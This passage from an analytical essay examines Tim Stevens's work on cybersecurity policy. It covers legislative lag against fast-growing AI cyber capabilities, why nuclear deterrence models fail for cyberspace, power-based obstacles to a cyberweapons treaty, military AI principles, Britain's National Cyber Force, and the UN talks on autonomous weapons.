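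The NCSC's annual review also holds that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", who own their networks, can change them and can decide what counts as acceptable behaviour on them. This is in tension with Chismon's warning, though he was describing the short term. Attackers can use what exists now, but according to the review, the defenders' advantage depends on investment and "disciplined adoption", which must come first.

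### Whether slow rules arrive too late

Part of the answer is that responders and legislators work on different timescales. Responders have to patch flaws within hours, and a parliament that tried to keep up with individual flaws would do it badly. Even responders need judgement as well as speed, because a severity score is not enough to decide which flaws to fix first. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, advises security teams to set priorities by whether attackers are using a flaw, how exposed the system is and what the business stands to lose.

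Stevens could also cite the age of the weaknesses. The NCSC says established good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen in the recent attacks, and its chief, Richard Horne, blamed decades of "doing tech on the cheap". The failures of 2026 therefore come largely from neglected long-term work, and a careful law passed five or six years ago would have helped more this autumn than an emergency one.

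But no such law exists, and haste is not the reason. Martin reports that the NCSC publicly called for a strategic policy agenda in 2025, after efforts to deal with insecure technology had stalled. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, wrote that year that "we know how to build secure products and services" but that the commercial incentives to do so were too weak. The British government has only now announced a consultation on making technology companies liable for breaches that their insecure products cause. Hardly any of the delay was spent on deliberation. Stevens would presumably call this torpor (his 2025 keynote mentions "policy lag"), and the essay does blame poor policy on people's unwillingness to work together. But it doesn't address the objection from 2026 that policy has a deadline to meet.

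In February, the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that rate continued, by the time a law that took 18 months to pass was finished, models could complete tasks about fourteen times as long as when drafting began. A law that names particular capabilities would already be out of date, but a law that makes sellers responsible for insecure products would not, because it does not depend on what attackers can do.

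AI also disrupts the scheme in a way that speed alone does not. When Stevens called automated systems "essentially 'dumb'", he could assign them the split-second responses and leave the thinking to people. The models that broke into the institute's test network spent hours forming and testing hypotheses, which is the timescale on which specialists work. If defenders respond with their own agents, software will be doing the work in which he expected people to write the rules.

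The British government is building such agents. It has allocated £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of AI agents meant to detect and block attacks at "machine speed". But according to Martin, Chismon said in September that making autonomous defence safe was an unsolved problem, and the agency had not yet published its research agenda on it. A related project to find weaknesses in government networks, called DROMOS (Greek for a race), began as a four-week pilot, and the government then extended it to live systems. In Stevens's order of events, people settle the rules and machines then act on them, but these projects may not follow that order.

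One fix would be to write principles slowly and let specialists change the settings quickly. Parliament might forbid software to disconnect a patient's monitor without a clinician's consent, but let each hospital adjust its alarm thresholds every week. Emergency powers could lapse after a year unless legislators renewed them. This would preserve most of Stevens's scheme but partly undermine his wider aim, because security staff and their suppliers would make the weekly adjustments, and he already thinks that agencies and big companies have too much say.

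## Governance and international norms for military and security AI

No one can legislate for foreign governments, so states that want to restrain one another have to threaten, bargain or persuade. Stevens has written about all three, mostly in relation to cyberweapons (malware used to harm an adversary's networks or systems). He has said much less about rules for military AI, and he may not agree with every attempt to apply the older arguments to it.

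### Why nuclear deterrence was a poor model

By 2012 American strategists had discussed deterrence in cyberspace for nearly two decades without producing a strategy for it. In *A Cyberwar of Ideas?*, Stevens (2012) blames much of this on their reliance on Cold War models. Deterrence means persuading an adversary that it would lose more than it gained by attacking. A state can threaten to retaliate (deterrence by punishment) or make the attack unlikely to succeed (deterrence by denial).

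Stevens takes six conditions for nuclear deterrence from the political scientist Patrick Morgan and finds that cyber deterrence, as many theorists proposed it, meets none of them. Nuclear deterrence assumed a severe military conflict, and there wasn't one. It assumed rational governments, but many attackers online were not governments. Retaliation requires knowing who attacked and from where, which victims often could not tell. The threatened damage has to be unacceptable, which is hard to achieve when the defender may be unable to find the opponent's assets, let alone hit them repeatedly. The threat also has to be credible, yet states kept their capabilities secret, had no rules of engagement and risked harming bystanders. Finally, the standoff has to be stable, but an exchange of cyberattacks could escalate into physical fighting.

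Strategists tended to fall back on deterrence by denial. Stevens reports the objection by Richard Harknett and colleagues that blocking an attack does not change the attacker's mind. An attack that took place and failed was not deterred, though the attacker might think twice about the next one. Stevens still thinks a deterrence policy that works some of the time is worth having, because a single failure online, unlike a nuclear one, does not threaten a society with destruction.

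Stevens thought norms might help restrain governments. A norm is a shared expectation about proper conduct, and a government may respect one out of conviction, out of habit or because others would penalise it for doing otherwise. Even the nuclear standoff relied on a norm, since both superpowers came to see the use of nuclear weapons as abhorrent in itself. *Norms, Epistemic Communities and the Global Cyber Security Assemblage* (Stevens, 2012) adds that norms come not only from diplomats but also from the engineers, police officers and soldiers who work on cybersecurity. These groups develop shared assumptions about what the problem is, which enter policy when governments ask them for advice.

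Stevens did not expect a taboo on cyberweapons to match the one on nuclear weapons. States wanted to keep using cyberweapons below the level of war, so he thought a norm of "acceptable" use was more likely than a norm against any use. He also doubted that norms would restrain criminals, terrorists or "rogue" states, and expected governments to continue looking for ways to punish them.

The forecast about acceptable use has held up well. American strategists later began to speak of "agreed competition", in which rivals learn through constant contact what each will tolerate. In a chapter of *Cyberspace and Instability* (2023), edited by Chesney, Shires and Smeets, Stevens and Joe Burton thought it was too soon to know whether this would bring stability, and warned that it might reduce stability if other states copied it. Agreed competition also put NATO in an awkward position, because the alliance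 had endorsed UN norms of restraint while its most powerful member was promoting a different norm.

The forecast about punishment has proved less accurate. In 2023 Stevens wrote in RUSI's *Evaluating the National Cyber Force’s ‘Responsible Cyber Power in Practice’* that the United States had given up on coercive deterrence. He added that Britain also rejected deterrence by punishment, which he said rested on "tired nuclear and conventional analogies". Both countries still tried to deny their adversaries room to act.

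Diplomacy has produced norms for states but no binding treaty on their conduct in cyberspace. Stevens told Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy in March 2025 that the international community had "singularly failed" to create one (*Oral evidence*, 2025). He described the 11 norms of responsible state behaviour negotiated at the UN and the Convention on Cybercrime as achievements, but said the difficulty was enforcement. The Convention binds its members, but it covers crime rather than states' own operations. One of the 11 norms asks states not to damage another country's critical infrastructure intentionally. Russia joined the consensus behind the norms in 2015, but Britain and the EU blame it for an attack on Poland's grid a decade later.

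### Who gains from having no treaty

*Cyberweapons* (Stevens, 2018) explains the lack of a global agreement in terms of power. Stevens uses the term broadly, to include the ability to settle what words mean as well as the ability to coerce people, and he identifies four ways power prevents an agreement.

The Tallinn Manual is a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, written by a group of legal experts at the invitation of a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia. It is not legally binding, but Stevens treats the process behind it as "productive power", roughly the power to define the terms that everyone else then has to use. For example, the Manual counts a cyber operation as an attack if it can reasonably be expected to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects, and most of its experts did not regard data as an object. On that reading, a wartime operation that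 erased a country's pension records might not be an attack, so the rules that protect civilians from attack might not cover it.

The Manual's drafters said they were only setting out where lawyers agreed and disagreed. *Interpretation Catalysts in Cyberspace*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, argues that they also clearly meant to push governments to develop the law. If they succeeded, the Manual could advance a treaty as well as obstruct one.

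The United States' position in the market for cyberweapons gives it "structural power", which comes from an actor's place in a system and does not depend on giving orders. Many cyberweapons rely on zero-days, software flaws unknown to the software's maker, which people trade both legally and illegally. The US National Security Agency devoted $25.1 million to secretly buying software flaws in the 2013 financial year. A government that buys flaws loses its investment when somebody patches them, so it has little reason to support a treaty that would close the market.

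That market has since become harder for the United States to buy in. *Crash exploit and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) reports that zero-days are getting harder to exploit and more expensive, and that middlemen with government connections push prices up further. American procurement is fragmented and risk-averse, while China outsources the work through a funnel-like system. DeSombre Bernsen advises the United States to compete with China for supplies. Stevens wrote about American power in this market, but rivalry between two large buyers is just as much of an obstacle to governance, because each can cite the other as a reason to keep buying.

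Internet technology imposes constraints of its own, which Stevens calls "institutional power". Programs are harder to inspect than missile silos because anyone can copy them without limit and send them through several countries over a network that doesn't check who sent them or why. This makes it hard to prove that someone has cheated on a treaty, which is easy to do. The constraint is partly a political choice, since engineers could in principle redesign the internet to identify its users. In the 2012 article Stevens called such proposals "deeply problematic" for the United States, where people value anonymity and the government was promoting internet freedom abroad.

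He also argues that diplomats' claims about sovereignty can mask "compulsory power", or coercion. An example in his 2012 article is the code of conduct that China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed to the UN General Assembly in 2011. It would have curbed hostile cyberattacks, but also the spread of information that threatened a country's stability or its "spiritual and cultural environment". Stevens pointed out that all members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, the regional body to which the four countries belonged, had tried to censor the internet, sometimes by physical force. A rule against interference between states could therefore protect a government that was coercing its own people.

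Western governments, by contrast, tend to interpret sovereignty in ways that leave more room for their own cyber operations. Pia Hüsch, another contributor to the RUSI commentary, wrote that Britain does this and that many states disagree with its interpretation. Burton and Stevens recall in Chesney and colleagues' book that in 2016 the United States carried out an operation against Islamic State inside German networks without consulting the German authorities.

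Stevens concludes that these obstacles are substantial but that people should still try to overcome them. This is hard because, on his account, some powerful states benefit from having no treaty. More meetings might clear up misunderstandings between governments, but they are less likely to change those states' interests. In 2012 he suspected that promoting norms was as much about appearing to do the right thing as about doing it. The best reason to persist is probably the modest one given in the American strategy he was examining then, that norms make states more predictable and so help to prevent the misunderstandings that lead to conflict.

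### Europe's exemption and NATO's list

Stevens was more positive about the European Union. In the 2021 interview with Science Media Hub, he praised it for putting law, ethics and its collective values at the centre of its work on AI, and thought it could export its vision of safe and secure AI. But he complained that it did not seem willing to discuss military uses. He accepted that national security is not an EU competence, but thought the EU could still help its members think through the problems, especially if its military structures were to remain compatible with American systems.

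Three years later the EU adopted its AI Act, which does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion respects the division of powers that Stevens had acknowledged, so it does not prove that the EU refused to have the conversation. A company that sells the same network monitor, the kind of software Stevens writes about, to a bank and a defence ministry must meet any requirements the Act sets for it. A version built solely for the ministry is exempt, so people it wrongly flags do not get the Act's protections.

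In his 2025 keynote, Stevens listed six principles for military AI on a slide headed "AI safety": legality, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. These are the principles of responsible use that NATO adopted in 2021, in the same order, with "legality" in place of "lawfulness". He was addressing reserve officers from NATO countries, so the slide is better evidence of what he wanted them to know than of any ethical theory of his own.

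Suppose a program recommends bombing a warehouse. Under these principles, the warehouse must be a lawful target and an identifiable officer must answer for the strike. Staff should be able to trace the recommendation to the data behind it. The army should have tested the program on similar targets, checked that it does not treat one community's ordinary traffic as suspicious, and kept the ability to switch it off. An army could do all this and still hit the wrong building because an enemy had poisoned the data. NATO's text includes security under reliability, but Stevens gave "AI security?" a separate heading and left it blank.

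Stevens's closing slide lists "policy lag" and "doctrine?". Doctrine, which is what armed forces teach about how to fight, would have to turn a word like "governability" into instructions about which officer may shut the system down and how the unit carries on without it. The slide also lists rising military spending on AI, so units may well receive the systems before anyone has written those instructions. His case for slow policymaking doesn't help here, because soldiers who already have the software need to know how to use it.

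### Whether responsibility puts Britain at a disadvantage

Britain has also published principles for its cyber operations. The National Cyber Force, which the government formed in 2020 to conduct offensive operations, set them out in *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023). It promises to keep its operations precise, accountable and calibrated.

In *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects*, MacColl, De Angelis and colleagues (2026) ask whether this commitment puts Britain at a disadvantage against its adversaries, and perhaps its allies. Stevens, one of the book's four editors, co-wrote the introduction, which raises the question without settling it. The editors note that it is hard to settle partly because researchers have almost no primary evidence about what the force does. The force paid for the book, although some chapters are critical of its approach.

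The contributors disagree. Charl van der Walt and his co-authors argue that Russia and China also face constraints, and that Britain's principles could strengthen its operations if it stopped applying them in a narrowly technical way. Stefan Soesanto and Wiktoria Gajos think the commitment may limit Britain's ability to run effective campaigns in wartime. An official of the force, writing as "DW", expects the principles to become irrelevant or too restrictive by the 2030s unless they evolve.

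Stevens told the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy that the force, unlike Britain's adversaries, cannot go into enemy networks to make mischief and interfere with civilian infrastructure. In 2023 he had written that cyber operations are a poor means of coercion. If he is right, Britain gives up little in peacetime by leaving foreign power stations alone, because attacking them would be unlikely to make an adversary back down. The argument is weaker in wartime, when the purpose of cutting the power may be to slow an army down.

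He was more worried about whether anyone could tell if Britain kept its word. He said Britain had "led the way" in working out what responsible cyber power means, and that a lawyer is always in the room when it plans military targeting. But he asked whether there was a "say/do gap", and thought the force lacked public scrutiny. He suggested that it describe some of its operations, as the National Crime Agency does after disrupting ransomware gangs. Such openness matters for norms as well as for democracy, because other governments have little reason to match a promise they cannot check.

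### The talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014. Russell's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022) defines them as weapons that, once activated, can attack objects and people "without further human intervention". By then, 30 countries, the UN secretary-general and the International Committee of the Red Cross supported a treaty, while more than a dozen countries were developing advanced versions of the weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *The story so far* reports that world leaders addressed the risks in the Pact for the Future. At UN consultations in May 2025, the campaign said that forces in Gaza and Ukraine were reportedly using weapons with worrying levels of autonomy (*Ethical Considerations Statement to UNGA informal consultations on LAWS*, 2025).

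There is still no treaty on autonomous weapons. The UN secretary-general had called for one by 2026, when the mandate of the UN's expert group was due to end. According to Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, states voting on what should follow could continue the preparatory talks, start negotiating a treaty or abandon the process. Even a vote to negotiate would only begin the drafting. A separate series of summits on responsible military AI, which began in The Hague in 2023, seeks voluntary commitments. At the third, in A Coruña in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration, but the United States and China did not.

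Stevens does not appear to have taken a public position on an autonomous weapons treaty. Applying his four obstacles to these talks extends his argument, and some of the obstacles fit better than others.

The power to define terms matters at least as much for military AI as for cyberweapons. A treaty limited to weapons that act without further human intervention would leave out software that recommends targets for an officer to approve, the kind of influence on human choices that concerned Stevens in 2020. But no outside group has the head start that the Tallinn Manual's experts had, because governments are arguing about definitions in the talks themselves, with campaigners present.

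Market position also matters for AI, although the sellers are different. The companies behind the strongest AI models sell mainly to civilians, and most of them are American or Chinese. A leading country has little reason to accept limits, and one that is catching up may suspect that a treaty would keep it behind. The United States and China both refused to sign in A Coruña, which fits this explanation but doesn't show that it was their reason.

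The design of the internet matters less for drones, because they are physical objects that inspectors can count and investigators can recover from a battlefield. But a drone's autonomy is in its software. Two drones with identical hardware may differ only in whether the program waits for a person's approval, and an update could remove that step overnight. An inspector would find it almost as hard to verify that the step is in place as to verify a ban on malware.

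Sovereignty is the weakest fit. Governments invoke national security to exempt military AI from ordinary regulation, but an exemption like the one in the AI Act does not by itself coerce another state. If security services used exempt systems to watch their own citizens, the exemption could hide coercion at home, as the 2011 code of conduct might have done.

The 2012 article also points to a way around reluctant great powers. Stevens warned against underestimating non-governmental organisations, citing research on the campaign against land mines. The campaign led to a 1997 treaty that the United States, Russia and China have never joined. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 270 organisations, is attempting something similar. By Stevens's reasoning, a treaty without credible force behind it would not deter the states most likely to break it. It could still stop companies in member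 states from making the weapons, and would make joint operations awkward for any ally that kept them.
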